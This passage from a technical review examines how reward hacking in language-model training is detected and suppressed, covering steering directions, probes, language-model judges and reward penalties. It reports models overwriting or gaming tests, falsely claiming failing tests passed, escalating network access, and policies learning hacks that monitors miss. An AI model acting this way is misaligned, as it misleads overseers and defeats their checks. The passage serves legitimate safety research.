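The last column is calculated from the other two. For checkpoints 6 and 25, EleutherAI gives errors ten times larger than those in the column, so some of its figures must be wrong. It describes the early estimates as too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The estimates became roughly accurate only when direct sampling would have found the exploits anyway, so a developer can't conclude from a low estimate that a model is unlikely to hack.

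The trend in the estimates was more useful than the estimates themselves. EleutherAI used the trend over the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit the model would later use more than 10% of the time, with an AUC of 1.00. But there were only 6 positive and 10 negative cases, and 8 of the negatives came from models that had not been trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to tell these models apart from one that had. All the models also learned from written examples instead of through reinforcement learning.

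The reason for the low estimates also matters for other early warnings. At checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning did not mention exploiting anything in 62.5% of the exploits. By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 16.7%. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as looking deliberate. The failed rewrites in the first phase described by Wu and Tang look similarly accidental. If the first hacks are accidental, a direction for taking shortcuts might miss them, because the model is not yet representing them as shortcuts.

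Activations might help to choose better samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and use its internal representations to choose which partly written responses to continue. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks. Their method needs no donor, but it could still miss an accidental exploit if the representations contain no sign of it.

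### Changing activations to test for a cause

A score that rises with hacking may only reflect the hack. Writing a fake test changes the activations, so a direction can track hacking perfectly without having any influence on whether the model hacks. Both could also rise because of something else, such as a harder task. Steering helps to separate these possibilities. Researchers add or subtract a direction while the model is working, keep the task and the weights the same, and see whether the hacking rate changes:

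```
h′ = h + α × R × v
```

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, R is the usual length of an activation, and α is the dose. A negative dose subtracts the direction. If applying the direction changes the hacking rate but applying an equally large random vector does not, the direction has some influence on hacking.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, did this with "task badness", a direction for a task that is going badly. They followed a method from Anthropic's interpretability team, which had reported in April 2026 that a direction for desperation causally increases reward hacking. They derived their direction from 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and it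 cheated 97% of the time. The table shows the effect of subtracting different directions at a dose of 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Random | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Hard task that is making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

On a second task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and adding desperation raised it to 83%. Since adding these concepts raised cheating and subtracting them lowered it, steering probably did more than disrupt the model. Some of the reduction may still not be specific to these concepts, since subtracting nostalgia also lowered cheating by 14 points. At moderate steering strength, the model still recognised that the tests were contradictory but kept trying honest fixes for longer.

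Doubling the steering strength to 0.5 stopped the cheating completely, but because the model no longer recognized that it was failing. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. When the hacking rate is low after steering, researchers therefore need to check whether the model still recognizes when its work fails.

The results in other models were mixed. In GPT-OSS 20B, subtracting the direction lowered hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase hacking. In Gemma-4-31B, adding the direction increased hacking on impossible coding tasks and subtracting it reduced hacking, but neither had an effect on a task where the model could copy a competitor's work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that Gemma did not treat the copying as cheating, because the instructions were ambiguous.

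Beigi and colleagues found that removing all three PRIME directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without a verifier fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model also produced more ordinary failures and fewer honest, partly correct solutions, so Beigi and colleagues do not consider removing the directions a clean way to prevent hacking. Wilhelm and Kao found that steering against their hacking direction made exploits less common with only some of the mixed adapters.

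A large dose can also have effects that natural changes in the activations do not. In Qwen, task badness rose by about 2.3% of the activation's length over the ten turns before a hack, roughly a tenth of the 0.25 dose. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation in this direction probably accounts for only part of the hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* uses a gentler method that changes an activation only when its score exceeds a limit, and only enough to bring the score down to that limit. The paper reports that this reduces hacking without greatly harming the model's abilities.

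A direction that influences hacking can still be a poor detector of it. The rise in task badness separated Qwen's cheating runs from its other runs with an AUC of only 0.77, and 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which cheating occurred in others. In GPT-OSS, honest failures scored as high as hacks.

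## Whether a detector's accuracy holds in a live training run

Researchers usually test detectors on sets of responses that contain plenty of hacks. In a live training run, hacks start out rare, nobody has labelled them, and they may differ from the examples used to build the detector. These problems arise even if the detector's output has no effect on training.

### Most early flags are wrong

A detector that catches 68% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses would perform similarly to two of the language-model judges that Wong and colleagues tested on code. Qwen3 235B caught 67.3% of hacks with a 3.5% false-positive rate, and GLM 5.1 caught 67.0% with a 4.2% false-positive rate.

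In each training step, the policy in their experiments wrote 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, for a batch of 256. If 1% of responses are hacks, the detector will on average flag

```
hacks:             256 × 0.01 × 0.68 = 1.7
honest responses:  256 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 12.7
precision:         1.7 / (1.7 + 12.7) = 12%
```

The same calculation for other shares of hacks gives:

| Share of responses that are hacks | Hacks flagged per batch | Honest responses flagged per batch | Precision |
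|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 12.8 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 12.7 | 12% |
| 5% | 8.7 | 12.2 | 42% |
| 10% | 17.4 | 11.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 87.0 | 6.4 | 93% |

Flags become reliable only when hacking is common, and by then a developer might notice the hacking by reading a few random responses. If every flag set off an alarm, the alarm would go off in practically every batch, even if the model never hacked. Early in a run, a flag is therefore weak evidence that a response is a hack, but still a reason to read the response.

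Hacks can be much rarer than 1%. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes got around network restrictions during training to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At a rate of 0.05%, only about 1 in 150 of the example detector's flags would be right. For half of them to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.03%.

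Sending the flagged responses to a second detector would reduce false positives. If 1% of all responses were hacks, and the second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, 65% of the responses that both flagged would be hacks. However, the pair would catch only 46% of hacks. Two detectors that read the same text probably share many of their mistakes, which is one reason to combine a text-based detector with one that uses activations.

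### Pooling flags over many steps

A developer may only want to know whether hacking has begun, which does not require every flag to be right. The example detector flags about 12.8 responses per batch when there are no hacks and 14.4 when 1% are hacks. Random variation between batches has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a single batch cannot reveal the difference. Over n steps, the difference adds up faster than the random variation:

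```
extra flags        = n × 256 × p × (r − f)
standard deviation ≈ √(n × 256 × f × (1 − f))
```

Here p is the share of hacks, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose an alarm goes off when the extra flags exceed three standard deviations. With 1% hacks, the expected excess reaches that threshold after about 42 steps, and the alarm has about an even chance of having gone off by then. With 5% hacks it takes 2 steps, and with 0.2% it takes more than 1,000.

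Even 42 steps can be too long, since hacks made up 92% of responses by step 20 in the mathematics runs by Wang, Pham and colleagues. Pooling is more useful when hacking spreads slowly.

The share of responses flagged, q, also gives an estimate of the share of hacks:

```
estimated share of hacks = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

Pooling data from more training steps will not correct the estimated share of hacks if the assumed false-positive rate, f, is wrong. Wong and colleagues set a deception probe to a false-positive rate of 5%, but it flagged 9.6% of honest code and caught 51% of hacks. If there were no hacks, a developer who assumed a rate of 5% would still estimate that (0.096 − 0.05) / (0.51 − 0.05) = 10% of responses were hacks.

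To get around this, Wong and colleagues suggest measuring the false-positive rate in the first 15 to 20 steps. If the model has not started hacking, every flag in those steps is false. Twenty batches contain 5,120 responses, enough to measure a 5% rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Hacking in 1% of responses would raise the share of responses flagged by about 0.6 points, so the measurement is barely precise enough to detect it. The method fails if the model hacks from the start, as it did in the medical-chat environment.

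The false-positive rate can also change later in training as the model's honest responses change. One cause is a change in how the model represents the same text. Scoring a fixed set of honest responses at every checkpoint, much as *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* does with its fixed solutions, would reveal this cause but not errors on a new style of honest response.

The calculation of 42 steps also assumes that false flags are independent, which is unlikely for 16 responses to the same problem. If false flags within such a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large, and the wait grows to about 168 steps. The standard coding set has 992 problems, so each problem, including any that tends to cause false flags, returns every 62 steps. A developer could therefore compare the flags on each problem with those from the previous pass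 through the data.

Pooling flags across batches does not identify which responses are hacks. If 12% of flags are right in one batch, about 12% are right across a hundred batches, so a developer who removes flagged responses from the training data would still remove mostly responses that aren't hacks.

### Hacks that differ from the examples

Pooling works only if the detector flags hacks more often than honest responses. This may have stopped being true in the biography environment. Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on hallucination data and lowered its threshold to catch more hacks. They report that it caught 68% of hacks in the training dataset, but only about 30% when hacking broke out.

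The 68% figure probably does not describe the hallucination data, because it also appears in the results for held-out biographies, alongside a false-positive rate of 32%. If that false-positive rate also held during the live run, the probe flagged hacks about as often as honest biographies. The number of flags would then have barely changed as hacking became more common.

The drop in recall has at least two possible explanations. The labelled hacks came from the final checkpoints of earlier runs, where invented claims filled the biographies, and hacks from earlier in training may be less extreme. The probe also influenced training in these runs, so the policy may have learned to write hacks that the probe missed. The 30% figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how well the probe would have performed if it had not influenced training.

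The same drop would also weaken the example detector with its lower false-positive rate of 5%. At a hack rate of 1%, its precision would fall from 12% to 6%, and it would need about 270 steps to raise an alarm instead of 42.

Some evidence suggests that a model's representations of hacking carry over between tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reports that methods derived from coding agents also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks. However, this result concerns changing the model's behaviour rather than detecting hacks.

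### Checking the output instead

A small experiment from 2026 suggests that a probe can have nearly perfect accuracy and still add nothing. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems, using a checker with a deliberate bug that made it also accept the answer you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this loophole by itself, so the researcher put that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, included an example that copied the hint, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time.

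A linear probe on the average activation separated hacks from honest answers with an AUC of 0.998 on new prompts. But comparing the answer with the hint identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to chance, so it gave no early warning.

The researcher then tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring at least four lines of working. The model learned to solve the problems instead, and hacking stayed near zero. The researcher concluded that hacks in this setup are either obvious in the output or too rare for training to reinforce.

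That conclusion does not hold for all models and tasks. The experiment used one tiny model and one training run per setting, whereas the larger models that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained did learn to copy leaked answers while giving plausible reasoning. Comparing responses with the hint also worked only because the hint was wrong. In the mathematics problems with disguised IDs, the leaked answer is correct, so honest solutions match it too, and the same check would flag every response that passed.

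Output checks also require someone to know the loophole. A developer who knew that the checker accepted a particular wrong answer would fix the checker. Such checks are more useful for loopholes that developers can anticipate but cannot easily close, such as an agent's ability to edit its test files. (The probe in this experiment had the same limitation, because its labels came from knowledge of the bug.)

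Other hacks have no fixed pattern to search for. An invented date looks like a real one, and agreeing with a patient is a hack only if the patient is wrong. Wong and colleagues tested a judge and two kinds of probe on such cases, with these AUCs:

| Environment | Qwen3 235B as judge | Probe trained on related behaviour | Probe trained on the actual hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
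| Medical chat | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biography | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The probes trained on actual hacks did much better than the judge, particularly in the two environments where a text search would not work. Letting the judge reason before answering did not raise its AUC in either environment. But these probes were trained on labelled examples that the judge did not have, and probes trained without them did about as well as the judge. The labels may explain more of the advantage than the activations do. Training a text classifier on the same labels would help settle this.

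GRIFT provides better evidence that internal signals add something beyond the response text. Its gradient fingerprints did clearly better than text embeddings clustered in the same way, until nearly every response was a hack. Text embeddings are a fairly crude summary of a response, so a strong language model might still find more in the text.

The evidence so far supports different detectors for different kinds of hack:

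| Kind of hack | Detector to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a fixed trace, such as a redefined test function | Text search or file comparison | Someone must know what to look for |
| Visible in the response but varied, such as hardcoded test cases | Language-model judge | Plausible explanations can mislead it |
| Copies a correct answer behind ordinary reasoning | TRACE, or GRIFT when hacks are neither rare nor dominant | Easy problems can also get high TRACE scores |
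| Invents facts or agrees with a user's mistake | Judge with a reliable reference, or a probe trained on labelled hacks | References and labels may not exist |

The best way to find a loophole that nobody has thought of is probably to have a judge read a sample of responses and to inspect examples from GRIFT's clusters. Both methods can easily miss hacks that are still rare.

### Cost per response

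A forward pass runs text through a model, and a backward pass computes gradients. Scoring a finished response takes one forward pass because the model can process all the tokens together, whereas writing a response takes roughly one pass per token. The table shows how much computation each detector adds to generating and training on a response.

| Detector | Forward passes through the policy | Backward passes | Judge calls |
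|---|---|---|---|
| Output check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe or concept direction | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRIFT | 1, plus any used to select layers | 1 | 32 per checkpoint |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TRACE, with 5 cuts and 5 answers at each | About one per token of 25 short answers | 0 | 0 |

A probe needs no extra pass through the model if the software saves activations as the model generates a response. Wong and colleagues used separate software to generate responses and record activations, which probably required one extra pass. GRIFT needs a separate gradient for each response, so it cannot simply reuse the training gradient, which is averaged over many responses.

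Which method needs less computation depends on the size of the models. The judge, Qwen3 235B, uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while the policy that Wong and colleagues trained has 4 billion, so the judge needs about 5.5 times as much computation to read the same text. GRIFT's forward and backward passes together need roughly as much computation as two forward passes through the policy, because the original weights stay frozen, so GRIFT would need less than this judge. The order could reverse for a frontier model, because the computation that GRIFT and TRACE need grows with the policy, while a judge can be much smaller than the model whose output it reads.

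A full run of 400 steps, with 256 responses per step, requires 102,400 judge calls. Computing GRIFT fingerprints for all of those responses would take about 19 hours, at the two thirds of a second per response estimated earlier from GRIFT's published running times. The training run itself takes 8 to 12 GPU-hours. These times may come from different hardware, but GRIFT looks better suited to occasional checkpoints than to every batch.

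Checking the flagged responses could take more resources than running the detector. If 1% of responses were hacks throughout, the example detector would flag about 5,800 responses over 400 steps, and about 5,100 of those would be honest.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic found the network workarounds in Claude Mythos Preview's training by reviewing text. It sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, used tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise them, and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.2% of episodes, the review also flagged the model for escalating its access when blocked, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden from it. Since a text review can miss implicit hacks, the true rates may be higher.

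Anthropic also used signals from inside the model. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and identified sparse-autoencoder features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, says Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, from one post-training snapshot. If Anthropic used the same autoencoder at other checkpoints, its features may have fitted them less well. A feature labelled "reward hacking" also needs testing for precision and recall like any other detector. If 0.05% of responses are hacks, even a few false positives per thousand responses would outnumber them.

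Internal signals can also show which behaviours training is strengthening. According to the outside summary's page on *Reward Hacking*, "task cheating" increased more during post-training than any other category of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic traced at least some of the effects to specific training data. The page also describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to prove an unprovable inequality. The activation for desperation rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped sharply when it settled on a trivial shortcut. A detector that read this signal only at the moment of the hack might therefore miss the hack.

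The system card reportedly includes a case where text decoded from the model's activations mentioned what a grader would probably check, but the model's chain of thought did not. An internal detector would be most valuable for this sort of hack, although a single case is little evidence of how common such hacks are.

Other developers' published work is less directly about reward hacking in training. For example, OpenAI has expressed interest in activation monitoring, and the Gemini probes are designed to detect cyberattack requests.

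In a later post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning get harder as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, which would leave fewer hacks for a detector to catch.

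## Acting on a detector during training

A developer can also use a detector to change what the model learns. The mildest way is to remove flagged responses from a fixed set once and fine-tune the model on the rest. The detector can instead act at every step of reinforcement learning, by removing flagged rollouts from the update or lowering their reward. Giving the detector more influence can suppress more hacking, but training then also favours hacks that the detector misses.

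### Filtering responses before fine-tuning

Wang, Pham and colleagues used GRIFT as a filter in four steps:

1. Train the model with the loophole present and stop before hacks dominate. They stopped at step 10 on Big-Math and step 20 on the programming problems.
2. Sample responses to the whole training set and keep those with correct answers.
3. Discard the responses that GRIFT classifies as hacks.
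4. Fine-tune the model on the rest with ordinary supervised learning.

They also tried TRACE and random selection in place of GRIFT. The table gives the results as percentages. In the two leaked-answer settings, true accuracy counts a problem as correct only if the model solves it both when the leaked answer is correct and when it is false.

| Training | Big-Math, true accuracy | Big-Math, with correct leak | Programming, true accuracy | Programming, with correct leak | AR-LSAT, accuracy |
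|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts throughout | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – | – |
| Loophole, no countermeasure | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 | 44.3 |
| Loophole, stopped early | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| Then random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 48.3 |
| Then TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| Then GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 53.5 |

GRIFT did best in all three settings, but the test sets are small:

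| Setting | Test questions | GRIFT's lead over TRACE | Lead in questions | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 440 | 2.1 points | 9 | 3.2 points |
| Programming | 271 | 7.9 points | about 21 | 3.4 points |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 3.1 points | 7 | 4.7 points |

The standard errors are calculated from the scores as if the two models had answered different questions, so the real ones may be somewhat smaller. Even so, only the lead on programming is clearly larger than chance would produce. The standard errors also leave out differences between repeated fine-tuning runs, which would add uncertainty, and the paper gives only one score for each method.

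The best evidence for the filter is that it reduced the models' reliance on the leak. Subtracting true accuracy from accuracy with a correct leak gives the share of problems that a model solves only when the leak is correct. On programming, this share was 29.9% when training stopped. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection reduced it to 9.5%, while fine-tuning on TRACE's selection raised it to 51.8%. On Big-Math, GRIFT's selection reduced the share much less, from 11.5% to 8.6%.

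Random selection also raised accuracy on Big-Math and AR-LSAT, so some of the improvement did not come from detection. Fine-tuning on correct answers helps a little even if many of them are hacks.

The main advantage of filtering is that the model wrote all the responses before GRIFT influenced it, so training could not have made GRIFT less accurate, although repeated rounds of filtering and sampling could. The main disadvantage is that reinforcement learning has to stop early. The filtered Big-Math model solved about 50 fewer test problems than the model trained on clean prompts, a gap far too large to be noise. A developer who resumed reinforcement learning afterwards would face the same loophole again.

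### Dropping flagged rollouts

Wong and colleagues let detectors act at every training step, mostly in the coding environment where the policy can overwrite the test function. They ran each condition with ten random seeds. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, even if it had overwritten them. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses or if the model's answers became nonsense.

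With screening, a flagged rollout does not count towards its group's average, and its reward has no effect on the update. With the standard penalty, a flagged rollout loses 3 points. The table shows the difference for a group of four rollouts in which the detector flags only the hack.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage without a detector | With screening | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 3.5 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
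| Hacks | 3.5 | +1 | dropped | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

Screening stops training from reinforcing the hack but, unlike the penalty, does not discourage it. This mattered even when Wong and colleagues screened with perfect labels. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs, although no response labelled as a hack ever received an advantage.

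The cause was the definition of a hack, which excluded responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. These responses stayed in the update and received reward, so training reinforced overwriting the tests. The policy then also overwrote them when its solution was wrong. Screening removed those responses, but the policy kept producing them.

A detector that also flags attempted hacks would avoid this problem, even if its false-positive rate looked worse by the strict definition. But screening out more rollouts shrinks the batch. If screening removes most of a group, the remaining rollouts often have identical rewards, so the group gives no learning signal.

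Screening had mixed results with imperfect detectors. Changes in the model's activations did not make the deception probe less accurate, but hacking still spread through responses that the probe could not detect from the start. With the language-model judge, screening worked no better than a penalty.

### Penalising flagged rollouts

In most runs with the standard penalty, the policy still learned to hack, whether the deception probe or the Qwen3 235B judge flagged responses. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, while those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups solved fewer than models trained without the loophole.

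To find out how much the pattern of a detector's errors matters, Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping the true labels at random. The policy cannot learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. For a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, the expected rewards are

```
hacking:  0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5             = 0.80
solving:  0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25
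```

The detector misses 10% of hacks and wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, which is roughly the policy's success rate when hacking usually emerges. They therefore receive more reward on average than hacks do.

The same calculation works for any detector. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a success rate of q,

```
hacking:  3.5 − 3r
solving:  0.5 + 3q − 3f
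solving pays more if q > 1 − (r − f)
```

The last three columns below apply these formulas to the recall and false-positive rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Reward for hacking | Reward for solving at q = 35% | Success rate at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 | 100% |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
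| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 59% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |

The probe's failure is unsurprising because hacking would have earned more reward than solving even if the probe had kept the accuracy it had before training. By this calculation, the judge should have done clearly better than the 70% simulated detector, but the simulated detector suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well. This suggests that the judge became less accurate during training, and it supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy before training is a poor guide.

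Averaging across problems also obscures the incentive to hack the hardest ones. With the 90% detector, an honest attempt at a problem the policy never solves earns only 0.2 on average, while a hack earns 0.80. This helps explain why easier training problems reduced hacking. On the easiest set, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set. Doubling the length of these runs to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

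The size of the penalty also matters, because a 3-point penalty only cancels the reward the hack earned. If a flagged hack appears in a group with three wrong answers, all four rollouts have a reward of 0.5, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage the hack. If the detector misses the hack, the hack's advantage is +1.73.

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's size, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the detector's score. They measured the detector's influence by the average size of its penalties in the first 20 steps, relative to the rest of the reward. Hacking tended to be lower when the detector had more influence (a correlation of −0.65), and small or rare penalties did not stop hacking at all.

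Very strong penalties caused a different failure, in which models produced useless answers that the probe did not penalise, and neither solved the problems nor hacked. This collapse occurred in 40% of runs when the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution.

### Results in the other two environments

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical-chat and biography environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. With the probes, they switched from penalties to screening. They also used a more capable model as the judge. The table shows how the hacking rate changed compared with training without a detector.

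| Environment | Detector | Standard penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | no reduction | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | no reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved detectors reduced hacking to the rate of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not change with the judge. The probe reduced hacking this much even though it was very inaccurate, flagging 75% of hacks but also 48% of other responses at its new threshold. This loophole may have been easier to counter, because a hack received only half the reward of a correct answer.

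On biographies, the judge did far better than the probe. Its success required both the lower threshold and the stronger judge. The easier prompts and the switch to screening made the probe's results slightly worse. A strong language model probably knows enough about famous people to recognise many invented claims, while the probe had learned from hallucinations in other kinds of text.

The judge repaired only part of the damage from hacking. The fact-checker could confirm 11% of claims from models trained without a detector, 32% from models trained with the improved judge, and 49% from models trained without the loophole. The overall performance score fell from 1.46 to 1.25 with the judge, because the score counts detail and the hacking models made far more claims.

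To get these results, Wong and colleagues chose the probes' final thresholds using labelled responses from the same environments. A developer facing an unknown loophole would not have those labels. They proposed measuring the false-positive rate early in the run instead, but did not test this.

### Changing advantages with the shortcut score

Wu and Tang gave a detector influence over nearly every update. Their method, Advantage Modification, compares the shortcut scores of the rollouts in a group and lowers the reward of those that score above average. With s_i for the shortcut score of rollout i and r_i for its reward, the method first computes

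```
z_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / max(std(s), 0.1)
```

It then changes the reward in one of two ways:

```
additive:        r_i′ = r_i − α × max(z_i, 0)
multiplicative:  r_i′ = r_i × (1 − α × σ(z_i))   if z_i > 0, otherwise r_i
```

Here σ is the logistic function, as in linear probes, and α sets the strength of the penalty, normally 2. The advantages come from the new rewards in the usual way. Rollouts with low shortcut scores get no bonus, because a bonus would reward the policy for lowering the score itself.

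The score must come from the response. Wu and Tang write that it comes from the prompt's last token, but then every z_i would be zero and no reward would change.

The example below uses invented shortcut scores of 5 for the hack and 1 for the other rollouts.

| Rollout | Reward | z | Ordinary advantage | Additive: new reward | Additive: advantage | Multiplicative: new reward | Multiplicative: advantage |
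|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 3.5 | −0.58 | +1 | 3.50 | +1.72 | 3.50 | +1.42 |
| Hacks | 3.5 | 1.73 | +1 | 0.04 | −0.80 | −2.45 | −1.41 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Wu and Tang apply the penalty before normalisation so that the group's mean and standard deviation reflect it. In the example, lowering the hack's reward also raises the honest solution's advantage from +1 to +1.72 or +1.42. A penalty subtracted after normalisation would lower only the hack's advantage, so the group's advantages would no longer average zero.

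Applying the penalty before normalizing rewards has a drawback when every rollout in a group earns the same reward before the penalty. Without the penalty, such a group would have no effect on training. With it, the rewards differ only because of the shortcut score, and dividing by their standard deviation makes these differences as influential as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

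The multiplicative version is also harsher than Wu and Tang's term for it, "discount", implies. Whenever z is positive, σ(z) is above 0.5, so with α = 2 the factor 1 − α × σ(z) is negative. This turns a positive reward negative for any rollout with an above-average score. With α = 1, the factor stays positive and a hack can still earn more than a wrong answer. This fits the results for Phi-4-mini, whose hacking rate dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% when α rose from 1 to 2 and then levelled off.

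These are the hacking rates after 200 steps of training with the loophole, in per cent:

| Model | No countermeasure | Direction removed while generating | Judge penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 72.3 | 31.6 | 64.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 47.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | – | – | 47.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | – | – | 44.0 | 16.0 |

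The multiplicative version also preserved more of the models' ability to solve coding problems. Without access to the test function, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the LeetCode test problems after this training, compared with 1.2% after training without a countermeasure and 15.2% after training without the loophole. Qwen3-4B solved 20.1%, compared with 11.5% without a countermeasure.

A simple judge came fairly close to Wu and Tang's method. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator, without describing the loophole, and penalised those it flagged. They say the judge did worse because it acts only while the model generates responses. That explanation fits the method that removes the shortcut direction during generation, but the judge's penalty changes the training reward, as Advantage Modification does. Wu and Tang chose α using the Phi-4-mini results, which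 slightly favours their method on that model.

Comparing rollouts within a group has drawbacks when all of them are honest or all are hacks. If all are honest, the formula still penalises those with above-average shortcut scores. This should slow learning, but Phi-4-mini did about equally well with and without the method when there was no loophole (15.0% and 15.2%). If all are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, which may be one reason hacking never disappeared.

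### Loss of accuracy under training pressure

A policy penalised by a detector can keep hacking while the detector comes to score it as clean. In the first three runs that Wong and colleagues trained against the Qwen3 235B judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, dropped by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. A developer therefore can't assume that a second language model will detect the hacking that the first has started to miss.

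Stronger judges remained more effective during training. GLM 5.1 was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B before training (85.2% against 85.7%), but models trained against it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Probes trained on actual hacks also did well. Wong and colleagues trained a coding probe on hacks from three runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty from the probe and saw no hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but its scores for the same text changed substantially during those runs. Running the same training twice, once to collect hacks and once to prevent them, would be too expensive for most developers.

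A detector can also deteriorate during a run that shows no other sign of a problem. In one run with a sensitive deception probe, the policy never hacked, so every flag was a false positive. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at first and almost none by step 400. On a fixed set of hacks from other models, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%. A developer would not have noticed this from the responses or the hacking rate. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend checking how the probe's scores for fixed text change, whatever the model's output looks like.

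### Why activations can shift without a gradient through the probe

There is a reason to expect a reward penalty to leave the model's activations mostly alone. Let p_i be the probe's score for response i and λ the size of the penalty. Leaving out normalisation, the two ways to train against a probe are

```
penalty in the reward:  Σ_i (r_i − λ p_i) × ∇θ log πθ(y_i | x)
penalty in the loss:    Σ_i [ r_i × ∇θ log πθ(y_i | x) − λ ∇θ p_i ]
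```

The term ∇θ p_i is the gradient through the probe. Training uses it to change the weights so that the same text gets a lower score. A reward penalty lacks this term because it treats p_i as a fixed number that makes a response more or less likely. By this argument, a policy trained with a reward penalty should learn to write different text, and its representation of any given text should change only as a side effect.

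Wong and colleagues nevertheless found large changes. They measured representation drift, the probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a negative drift means the text now looks more innocent to the probe.

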